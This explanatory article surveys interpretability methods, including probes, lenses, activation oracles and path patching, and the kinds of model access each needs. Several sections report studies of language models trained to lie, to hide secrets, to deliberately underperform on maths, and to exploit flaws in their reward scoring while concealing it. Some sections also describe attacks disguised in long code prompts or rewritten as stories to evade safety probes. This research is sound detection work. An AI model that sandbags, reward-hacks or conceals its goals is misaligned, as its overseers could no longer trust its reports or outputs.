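# Which interpretability methods need which kinds of access to a model

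## What an interface to a model can expose

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most of this research now concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which predict how a text continues. A researcher may want to know where a model stores a fact, or whether its written reasoning matches the computation that led to its answer. To find out, the researcher has to access the network's internals, for example to copy out numbers it computes, replace some of them and watch the output, take derivatives, or work directly on the trained parameters.

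Whether anyone outside the developer can do those things depends on how the developer distributes the model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, distinguish closed models from open-weight models. A closed model accepts text through a chat window or similar interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. With an open-weight model, anyone can obtain the complete weights, the tokenizer and enough code to run the model on arbitrary input. An arrangement between the two is possible in principle. A developer could keep the model on its own servers and offer an application programming interface (API), a service to which other people's programs send requests, that returns more than text. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, investigated what outside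 researchers would need from such a service and examined the idea of granting the minimum access their work requires. That minimum differs a good deal between methods because of what the model computes and in what order.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of similar layers. To make sizes concrete, this section uses an illustrative model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096, 64 attention heads per layer and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers. Its proportions are ordinary, though it matches no particular released model.

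Suppose a user sends a model the words "The truth is the". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Here each word is one token, and the one to trace is the last, "the".

The model first copies the row for "the" from the embedding matrix, which holds a row of 4,096 numbers for each vocabulary entry. This vector doesn't yet depend on the rest of the sentence. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every later block adds its output.

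The vector then goes through the 60 layers. Each layer consists of an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), and in the usual design both take in a normalised copy of the residual stream, rescaled to a steady size, and add their result to the original:

x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

Attention is the only step that moves information from one token position to another. Each of the 64 heads multiplies the normalised vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 4,096 / 64 = 64 numbers long. For the token "the", a head takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and divides the scores by 8, the square root of 64. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The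 head's result is the weighted average of the values. If the weight on "truth" is large, the result consists mostly of the value from "truth". A fourth matrix maps the 64 results, joined end to end, back to a vector of 4,096 numbers for the residual stream. The calculation uses no later tokens, so the vectors at a given position stay the same whatever text follows.

The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that expands it to a longer list of, say, 16,384 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to 4,096 numbers. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons.

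After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. This gives the logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The server uses these to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

The matrices in this account are the model's weights, which are set by training and stay the same for every user and prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the illustrative model has about 13 billion weights, which take up 26 GB. The vectors are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. A server that only has to produce text can discard most of them as it goes. One residual-stream vector takes up 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes. There is one at every token position after every layer, so for a 1,000-token prompt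 the residual stream takes up 1,000 × 60 × 8,192 = 491,520,000 bytes, or about 490 MB, compared with about 5 kB for the text of the prompt. The 490 MB excludes everything computed inside the blocks, such as queries, head outputs and neuron activations.

When a server generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the server stores them in a KV cache and runs only the newest token through the layers. The cache does not include the residual stream, so to provide those vectors for a cached token, the server must have saved them or must run the token again.

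A forward pass computes everything from the embedding to the logits. A backward pass starts from a single number computed at the end, such as the logit for "truth" minus the logit for "lie", and applies the chain rule layer by layer back towards the input. At each activation it produces a gradient, a vector of the same length whose entries give the rate at which the final number would change if the corresponding entry of the activation changed slightly. The chain rule uses the activations from the forward pass, so the server has to keep or recompute them, which text generation alone doesn't require.

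### The access primitives

An access primitive is one basic operation that an interface allows on a model. Text output is the least informative primitive, and text from a commercial product may not reflect the language model alone. Michaelov and colleagues point out that such a product can include a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and even several models, and that an outsider cannot separate their contributions. For example, a refusal may come from a filter outside the model, in which case studying the model's activations would not explain it.

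An interface can also return scores for possible next tokens, as logits or log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its softmax probability. It equals the token's logit minus a quantity that is the same for all tokens at that position, so the two differ little in content. The number of tokens covered matters much more. An interface may return the score of the token it generated, of the few most likely tokens, of tokens the user names, or of the entire vocabulary. Michaelov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a story about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something else. To test whether a model's predictions are consistent with the physical world, a researcher would compare the probability of "leaves", which is unusual but possible, with that of "water", which is impossible. Both words may be missing from the few most likely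 tokens, so a list of those may not allow the comparison. Asking the model to state the probabilities is not a substitute, because the numbers it writes are not guaranteed to match its output distribution.

Read access lets a researcher receive activations from a forward pass, and write access lets them change activations during the pass and see the effect. Both apply at hook points, which are named places in the computation where an activation can be read or replaced, such as "the residual stream after layer 30" or "the neurons of the MLP block in layer 16". *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working interface that offers both kinds of access. NNsight is an open-source library for writing experiments, and NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a shared service that runs them on large open-weight models it already has in memory. The library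 expresses each experiment as a graph that it attaches to the model's own computation. A "getter" brings a value out of the model and a "setter" sends one back in.

Their opening example uses the same prompt, "The truth is the", on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The code sets three neurons of one MLP block to 10 at the last token and lets the rest of the pass run, which changes the most likely next token from "truth" to "lie". The server sends back only the values that the researcher marks for saving, so an experiment can read or change activations in every layer and return a single word. The 490 MB has to cross the network only if someone wants a local copy. The graph also cannot contain loops. A researcher cannot take an activation from layer 40 and insert it at layer 10 of the same run, because the value at layer 40 depends on layer 10. That experiment takes two runs, one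 to save the vector and another to insert it.

Gradient access lets the user run a backward pass and receive derivatives with respect to activations or inputs. The interface has to let the user choose which number to differentiate, because the gradient of the wrong quantity would not address the user's question.

Bulk export is read access to activations for millions to billions of tokens, a scale that requires different engineering. A provider that can easily return a few vectors for one prompt may be unable or unwilling to hand over terabytes.

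A researcher who has the weights can do all of the above, given enough hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 530-billion-parameter model that needs about 1 TB of GPU memory just to load in 16-bit precision, spread over several connected computers. In their survey of 184 interpretability papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although far better open-weight models were available by then. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure barriers are part of the cause. The survey predates the strongest open-weight models of 2026, whose size makes the hardware problem worse.

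Training checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The final weights do not contain this history, so researchers need checkpoints to study when or how a mechanism formed. Few developers publish them. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families released with checkpoints, training data and training code.

The amounts of data involved differ by many orders of magnitude:

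| Access primitive | What the user receives | Size in the illustrative model |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Generated tokens | About 5 bytes per token |
| Log-probabilities | Scores for 20 likely tokens | About 120 bytes per token |
| Full logits | Scores for the whole vocabulary | 200,000 bytes per token |
| Read access | Residual-stream vectors | 8,192 bytes per token and layer |
| Write access | Output of the altered run | 8,192 bytes to upload for each replaced vector |
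| Gradient access | Derivatives at chosen hook points | 8,192 bytes per token and layer |
| Bulk export | Residual-stream vectors for a corpus | 8.2 TB per layer for a billion tokens |
| Weights | All trained parameters | 26 GB |
| Training checkpoints | Parameters at several stages of training | 26 GB for each stage |

The full logits for one token take as much space as the residual stream at 24 layers, so bandwidth would not be a good reason for a provider that already sends complete logits to withhold one layer's activations.

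Some of these operations include others, but they can't all be ranked from shallow to deep access. Full logits include the log-probabilities, bulk export includes reading, and the weights allow everything except the study of earlier checkpoints. Fine-tuning is the clearest exception. A fine-tuning service continues a model's training on examples that the customer uploads, so the customer changes the weights but sees no activations or gradients, and usually sees only the new model's text. OpenAI has sold such a service and is now winding it down. It closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, restricted it further on July 2, and will accept no new jobs from January 6, 2027.

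A provider can also offer read and write access separately. It could let users add a vector to the residual stream but return only the resulting text, or it could return activations but allow no changes. Common labels don't show these differences. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access for outside evaluators into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. It places fine-tuning at the grey-box level, with logits and activations, although the definition it cites from Casper and colleagues (2024) counts fine-tuning as white-box. A researcher planning an experiment can't tell from the label "grey-box access" whether a particular operation will work, so a list of primitives with their hook points is more useful.

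### What closed models expose to the public in late 2026

The public can get almost none of this from closed commercial models. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues wrote that they knew of no closed model that returned internal states. They also knew of none that gave probabilities for tokens the user chose since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs served through APIs. No public counterexample on internal states has appeared since. The closest thing to an exception was an older trial in which Anthropic gave interested developers access to a subset of Claude's internal features, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*. Developers could strengthen a concept and see how the output changed, but this write access was limited to directions the company had picked.

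Log-probabilities have also become scarcer. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), most users of frontier models can at best get log-probabilities for a few likely tokens. Several recent models don't return even those. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, as supporting neither log-probabilities nor custom sampling settings. The earlier GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned log-probabilities when a developer switched reasoning off, according to the user report *GPT-5.1/5.2*, but Astra has no setting to switch reasoning off.

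Google moved in the same direction within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Later a developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that the newer models returned none while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. According to a reply on Google's forum, this was intended for the whole 3.X series. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a policy page, but it agrees with what the developer observed. Anthropic's compatibility layer for requests in OpenAI's format ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves the field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

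Access is quite different inside the companies. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists monitoring that directly inspects a model's internal activations among the techniques Anthropic's interpretability team most needs to improve and deploy. A few outsiders now have inside access too, under negotiated terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see the model architecture.

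Everyone else who wants activations works with open-weight models, either on their own machines or through a hosted service. NDIF is one such service, and Michaelov and colleagues mention a European counterpart, eDIF. Hosted services can also disappear. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained sparse autoencoders on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and offered public access to them through an API. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features. According to a notice at the top of Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the company deprecated the API in February 2026.

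## Reading activations: probes, lenses and text descriptions

Many methods need only read access to a model's activations. The researcher sends text to the model, gets back vectors of, for example, 4,096 numbers each, and analyzes them on their own computer. The main task is to turn these vectors into a statement about the model, such as "this answer is a lie", and the most common tool for that is a linear probe.

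### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier with one weight for each entry of an activation. Training one requires labelled examples. For *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) collected them from Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, using 1,000 factual questions. One kind of system prompt asked for true answers and another for false ones, which gave 1,000 examples labelled honest and 1,000 labelled deceptive.

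Next, the researcher runs each example through the model and reads the residual stream at one layer. Kumar used the last token of each answer, because by then the model has committed itself to a true or false reply. In the illustrative 60-layer model, each example yields a vector h of 4,096 numbers. The probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a list of 4,096 weights, b is a single number and w·h is their dot product with the activation. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the answer is deceptive. If w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5, and if it is 2, p is 0.88. To fit the probe, a standard algorithm searches for the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability across the training examples. Statisticians call this logistic regression.

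A good score on the training examples means very little, because with 1,000 examples and 4,096 weights, some w will nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during fitting and score the probe on held-out examples. Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the split. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) had several transcripts about each factual statement, so they put each statement's transcripts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

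Held-out examples still resemble the training examples, so a harder test uses data of a different kind. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher p than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On held-out questions, Kumar's probes scored at least 0.998 at all four model sizes. In the largest model, the same probe scored 0.46 on role-play that involved deception. It scored 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, which means it usually gave the honest answer a higher p than the deceptive one. More varied training data fixed a different failure, on answers in unusual styles such as slang or sarcasm. After training on four such styles, the probe for the largest model averaged 0.983 on four others.

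A difference-of-means probe requires no fitting. It uses the difference between the average activations of the deceptive and honest examples as w. This works best when activations within each group vary equally in all directions. Usually they don't, and the directions that vary most for unrelated reasons add noise to the score. Logistic regression can give those directions less weight, but it can also overfit a small training set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, treated the choice as one more setting to tune on validation data. Difference of means also needs less access than logistic regression. It requires only two average vectors, 16 kB in total, which a server could compute without releasing the activations of any single example.

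For logistic regression, the researcher needs a vector for every example. In the illustrative model, 1,000 examples of 200 tokens at one layer take up 1,000 × 200 × 8,192 bytes, or 1.6 GB. If the server averages over each example's tokens first, this falls to 8 MB. For a linear probe that scores a text by averaging its token scores, this gives the same result, because the average of the dot products equals the dot product with the average. Other ways of combining tokens need each token's vector. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a study of Llama 3.3 70B, compares several of these, including the highest score of any token and the highest average over a moving window. Researchers rarely know the best layer in advance, and reading all 60 takes 490 MB with averaging and 98 GB without.

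### Probes that the provider runs

A provider can also keep the activations on its servers and return only one score per text. The user uploads w and b, about 8 kB in total, and names the layer and the rule for combining tokens. The server computes the dot products during the forward pass. Either the provider fits the probe on labelled texts from the user, or the user fits it elsewhere, for example on a copy of the model under a stricter agreement. Small numerical differences between the machine used to fit the probe and the one used to run it should not matter much. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) covers 768 probes and found that a probe trained on prompts under one batch size and numerical precision worked under another as long as the input was the same.

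Returning only scores can still reveal the full activation if users can choose w. A user could send 4,096 probes for the same text, each with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, and each score would be one entry of the activation. To prevent this, a provider has to approve the probes, limit their number per text, or return only whether the score passes a threshold.

Developers already run probes on their own products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts wrote and labelled attack prompts, and many of the harmless examples came from ordinary user traffic with personal information removed. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth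 as much as asking a language model to check each request.

When the team hid attack requests in prompts filled with computer code, close to a million tokens long, a simple linear probe averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of them. Averaging explains this well, because if 100 tokens out of 900,000 carry the request, they contribute about 0.01% of the score. The team selected a probe that passes each activation through a small neural network, then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3.03% of the same attacks. The team couldn't have used this probe through an interface that returned only averaged activations. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory.

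Averaged over all test sets, the weighted error was 6.18% for the simple probe, 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Sending Flash only the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. The selected probe still missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Google has since put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar combination at Anthropic, where linear probes and a small language model together resisted attacks better than the small model alone while using a hundredth of its computing power.

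### How much activations add to lie detection

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to hidden layers improves lie detection over text and log-probabilities alone, using four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They trained small neural networks to tell lies from honest replies, first with only the text, then with a summary of the log-probabilities, and then with hidden layers added one at a time, starting from the layer closest to the output. Without hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. For this task, a provider could give outside auditors most of the benefit by returning one late layer, averaged over the reply, although detection kept improving with more layers on one of the four models, Mistral.

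The benefit was much smaller on types of lie the probes had not trained on. With all the data and all the layers, the probes averaged 0.99 on the type they had trained on and 0.67 on the others. On one of those other types, in which a model picks a wrong answer under pressure, probes with access to hidden layers did slightly worse than log-probabilities alone.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar drop when they changed how the lying arose. They tested 31 open-weight models prompted to lie, then fine-tuned 13 models to have a secret and deny it. The secrets included a belief about the user's gender and a habit of deliberately doing badly on maths questions. The team discarded transcripts in which a fine-tuned model's written reasoning didn't clearly show that it knew the secret, since a model that has come to believe a false statement isn't lying. They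 scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest replies.

| Detector | What it needs | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply's tokens | Read access | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | Read access and a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on 50 unrelated yes/no questions | Log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.85 | 0.50 |

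The log-probability classifier did as well as the better probe on prompted lies without access to activations, but it did no better than guessing on trained lies. The second probe did best and required only one vector per reply. A language model that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but selecting the transcripts by their reasoning gave it an advantage.

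An earlier study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the study's code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. A researcher who gets only yes-or-no answers from a provider's probe can't check for errors like this.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A successful probe shows that a classifier can predict the label from the activation, but not that the model uses that information. For example, the vector at the last token of "The truth is the" may well encode the earlier word "truth" in a form that no later layer depends on.

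The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the label. Kumar found that in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probe scored these almost the same as real lies, with an AUROC of 0.998 against 1.000 in the largest model. It therefore seems to detect that the model has been instructed to deceive. Kumar notes that this might amount to an intention to deceive, but a probe that recognises a type of prompt would give the same result. The transfer results of Goyal and colleagues fit the simpler explanation, that the probe recognises the prompt. On Llama, their probes' performance dropped least on the one new type of lie whose system prompts could also tell the model to lie.

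A third possibility is that the probe has learned the task by itself, which researchers check with control tasks. These keep the activations and the probe design but replace the real labels with arbitrary ones. In a probe for parts of speech, for example, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that it keeps in every sentence. Because the tags are arbitrary, the model would not have learned to represent them, and a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. If the probe scores almost as well on the random tags as on the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. A control task reuses the same activations, so it needs no further access to the model.

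Control tasks can't show that the model uses the information, however. To test that, the researcher has to change the activation during a run and see whether the output changes, which takes write access. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Cooney and colleagues point out that an auditor can use a detector that responds to something correlated with lying, as one tool among several. Such a detector isn't enough to support a claim like "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal".

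### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens has no weights to fit, so it can't learn a task by itself. It takes the residual stream after some middle layer and applies the last two steps of the model to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

lens logits = W_U · norm(h)

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Both can be applied to a middle layer's vector because every layer adds to the same running vector, so the middle layer's vector has the same length and roughly the same format as the last layer's. For "The truth is the", a researcher could apply the lens after each of the 60 layers and see where "truth" first becomes the most likely next token.

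Reading activations at all 60 layers produces about 490 kB per token, but the lens also needs the final normalisation and W_U from the model's weights. In the illustrative model, W_U takes up about 820 MB, or 3% of the total. A provider that won't release W_U can apply the lens on its own servers and return the ten most likely tokens at each layer, which takes up less than 4 kB. A researcher can also calculate W_U if the interface returns both the final normalised vector h and the full logits z, because z = W_U · h for every token. With 4,096 independent vectors, these linear equations have one solution, although rounding makes a larger sample advisable.

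The logit lens often gives poor results in early layers, where the vectors may not yet be in the format that the unembedding matrix expects. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix A and vector c for each layer:

tuned lens logits = W_U · norm(A·h + c)

Training adjusts A and c so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. This requires the activations and final logits for a large sample of text, and the lens has about 17 million parameters per layer in the illustrative model. A researcher who has W_U can train the lens without running a backward pass through the model, because the derivatives go only through the final normalisation and W_U. The objection to probes also applies to a trained lens, because A may learn to predict the model's final answer from information that the model hasn't yet turned into a prediction.

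### Describing activations in words

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, and a lens returns a list of tokens. Two newer methods use a second language model to describe an activation in sentences. They need read access to the model being studied (the target) and write access to the second model.

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the target. To use one, the researcher reads some vectors from the target and writes a question that starts with a placeholder token for each vector. After the oracle's second layer, the code adds each vector v to the activation h at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

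h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then continues as normal and writes an answer. Training used about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about system prompts, classified texts and predicted the words before or after the activations. This took 90 GPU hours for Llama 3.3 70B. Even with one vector per example, training would require 8.2 GB of activations from the illustrative model.

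A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without being given questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA consists of two models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, that both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Reconstructions are scored by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is exact. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

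For both methods, the second model is the harder requirement. Each team built it from the target, so they had the target's weights. An outsider with read access to a closed model would need the provider to run the describing model, or would have to train a different model to accept the closed model's vectors. Once an NLA exists, its owner may be able to use it on later versions of the target. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss on lightly fine-tuned models. Running an NLA takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens per activation. Describing every token of a 1,000-token prompt at one layer means generating half a million tokens. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 16 GPUs a day and a half.

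The descriptions can also be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, NLA statements about the general topic of a text were accurate about 64% of the time, and specific quotes or numbers only 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that accurate reconstruction doesn't require a readable or meaningful description. The descriptions stay in fluent English because the developers first train both models on ordinary summaries and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

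Because the describing model is so capable, it may also infer its answer from the text around the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct that text from the vectors and answer from it, as any language model could. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that received the activations at 12 positions.

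A better test is to look for information that is absent from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. According to The Decoder, automated auditors equipped with an NLA found the cause of this behavior in 12% of runs without seeing the training data, while those with other tools almost never did. But the NLA started as a copy of this same model, so its weights already contained the secret. Karvonen and colleagues avoided that problem by training their oracle on the ordinary Gemma 2 9B, then applying it to 20 versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, which was based on the logit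 lens. The oracle's weights did not contain the secret words, so it could only have got them from the activations.

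## Choosing where to read: the residual stream or individual components

The probes, lenses and describing models covered so far can all work from the residual stream, and its vectors are the easiest activations to get. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes how the widely used library can return one vector per token at the end of each layer, plus the embedding. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, recently added a similar feature. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares vLLM's feature with the group's own tool on the open-weight model Qwen3-4B. vLLM returned 37 sets of residual-stream vectors per request, while the group's tool captured values at about 438 hook points, many of them inside the blocks, and collected about 13 times as much data. Whether a researcher needs the extra hook points depends on the method.

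### Recovering a block's output by subtraction

Over a whole layer, the attention and MLP updates to the residual stream combine into one:

post = pre + attention output + MLP output

Here pre is the vector that enters the layer and post is the vector that leaves it. In the usual design the attention block runs first, so there is also a vector between the blocks:

mid = pre + attention output

If an interface returns all three vectors, the researcher can calculate both outputs. The attention output is mid − pre, and the MLP output is post − mid. This takes two vectors per layer, because one layer's post is the next layer's pre. For a 1,000-token prompt in the illustrative model, the total is 983 MB instead of 490 MB.

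Some interfaces return only the residual stream vectors at layer ends. Subtracting the vector before a layer from the one after it gives the sum of that layer's attention and MLP outputs. If layer 30 raises the score for "truth" after "The truth is the", the researcher can't tell from this sum whether attention brought in information from the earlier word or the MLP block processed information already at the last position.

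Subtraction is also inexact. Servers often store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. If an entry of the residual stream is 100 and the attention block adds 0.2, the sum rounds back to 100 and subtraction gives 0. Later layers also receive 100, so subtraction correctly gives the change in the stream but not the block's output. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a capture tool that copies activations in the model's own storage format. Such a tool can't restore the lost digits.

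Some models have no midpoint. In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks take in the same vector in parallel and the layer adds their outputs together, so residual reads recover only the sum. Gemma 2 has a smaller problem: it normalises each block's output before adding it, so subtraction gives the normalised version. In either case, a provider can return the vector that the attention block adds instead of the midpoint. This vector takes up the same space, and the researcher can subtract it from post − pre to get the MLP block's contribution.

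### What stays hidden inside a block

You can't separate the outputs of individual attention heads by reading the residual stream. The attention output is the sum of 64 vectors, one from each head, and the individual vectors can't be recovered from the sum. Similarly, the MLP output doesn't determine the neuron activations, because the down-projection compresses 16,384 activations into 4,096 numbers. The attention pattern, the table of weights that a head gives to earlier tokens, never enters the residual stream.

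A researcher who has the weights can get around this by running the layer on their own computer. Given the layer's pre vectors for every token in a prompt, they can read everything inside it. In the illustrative model, a layer's weights take up about 400 MB. The choice of hook points therefore matters most for closed models, where outsiders have only what the interface returns.

| Method | What it reads or changes | Are residual-stream vectors enough without the weights? |
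|---|---|---|
| Probes, and sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream | Vectors at one or more layers | Yes |
| Logit and tuned lenses | Vectors at one or more layers | Yes, with the final normalisation and unembedding matrix |
| Steering, which adds a vector to change the output, and patching by layer and position | The same vectors, with write access | Yes |
| Transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input | Both sides of the MLP block | Yes, if the interface includes the midpoint |
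| Head attribution | Each head's output | No |
| Path patching | Head outputs, and the inputs to later heads' queries, keys and values | No |
| Attention-pattern analysis | Attention weights, or queries and keys | No |
| Neuron studies | Activations inside the MLP block | No |
| Expert routing | The router's scores or choices | No |

Path patching requires the most from an interface because it replaces one head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the model. A head computes its query, key and value from the same residual-stream vector, so overwriting that vector changes all three. To change only the query, a researcher needs a separate hook point for it.

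### What researchers have found with head-level access

In an early demonstration, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56.

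Working backwards from the output, the team used path patching to find three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raise the score for "Mary". At the last token, these heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy the name they attend to. The team then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the queries of the copying heads. These four attend to the second "John" and reduce the copying heads' attention to that name. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the logit difference when the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average.

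Head 10.0 (layer 10, head 0) raises the score for "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it, so their effects partly cancel in the block's total output. Both heads also attend to the names in much the same way, so their attention patterns don't distinguish them. The team needed each head's output to see that they write in opposite directions.

Head-level access did not make the explanation complete. When the team disabled all three copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps as large as 3.09.

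*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) repeats the experiment at both levels of detail. Patching the residual stream at all 12 layers and 15 token positions showed that the information about the name was at the name itself, then at the last token in the late layers. Patching single heads at the last token picked out heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, the same three as in 2022. The whole analysis took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

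Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave current models a short text in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what R contains. A model could update its record of the boxes at the swap, or keep the original record and apply the swap when the question comes. Patching the residual stream suggested that the models do the second. Information about the boxes affected the answer mainly through positions after the swap, while information about the sock went to the answer directly from its first mention.

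Oh and Demberg needed path patching to find out which parts of the model do this. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects. Like Wang and colleagues, they removed only heads, not MLP blocks, so the 38 heads do not fully account for the computation.

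The next test needed write access to the attention pattern. The researchers ran a second prompt with the boxes in a different order, and copied only the attention weights of one group of heads into the original run. The copied weights pointed to "rabbit" in the original prompt, and the logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. The control used a second prompt with different objects in the same arrangement, and copying the weights raised the logit of the new object by only 0.26. The attention weights of these heads therefore determine which position the heads read from and don't carry the object itself. Overwriting the residual stream would have changed both the position and the object.

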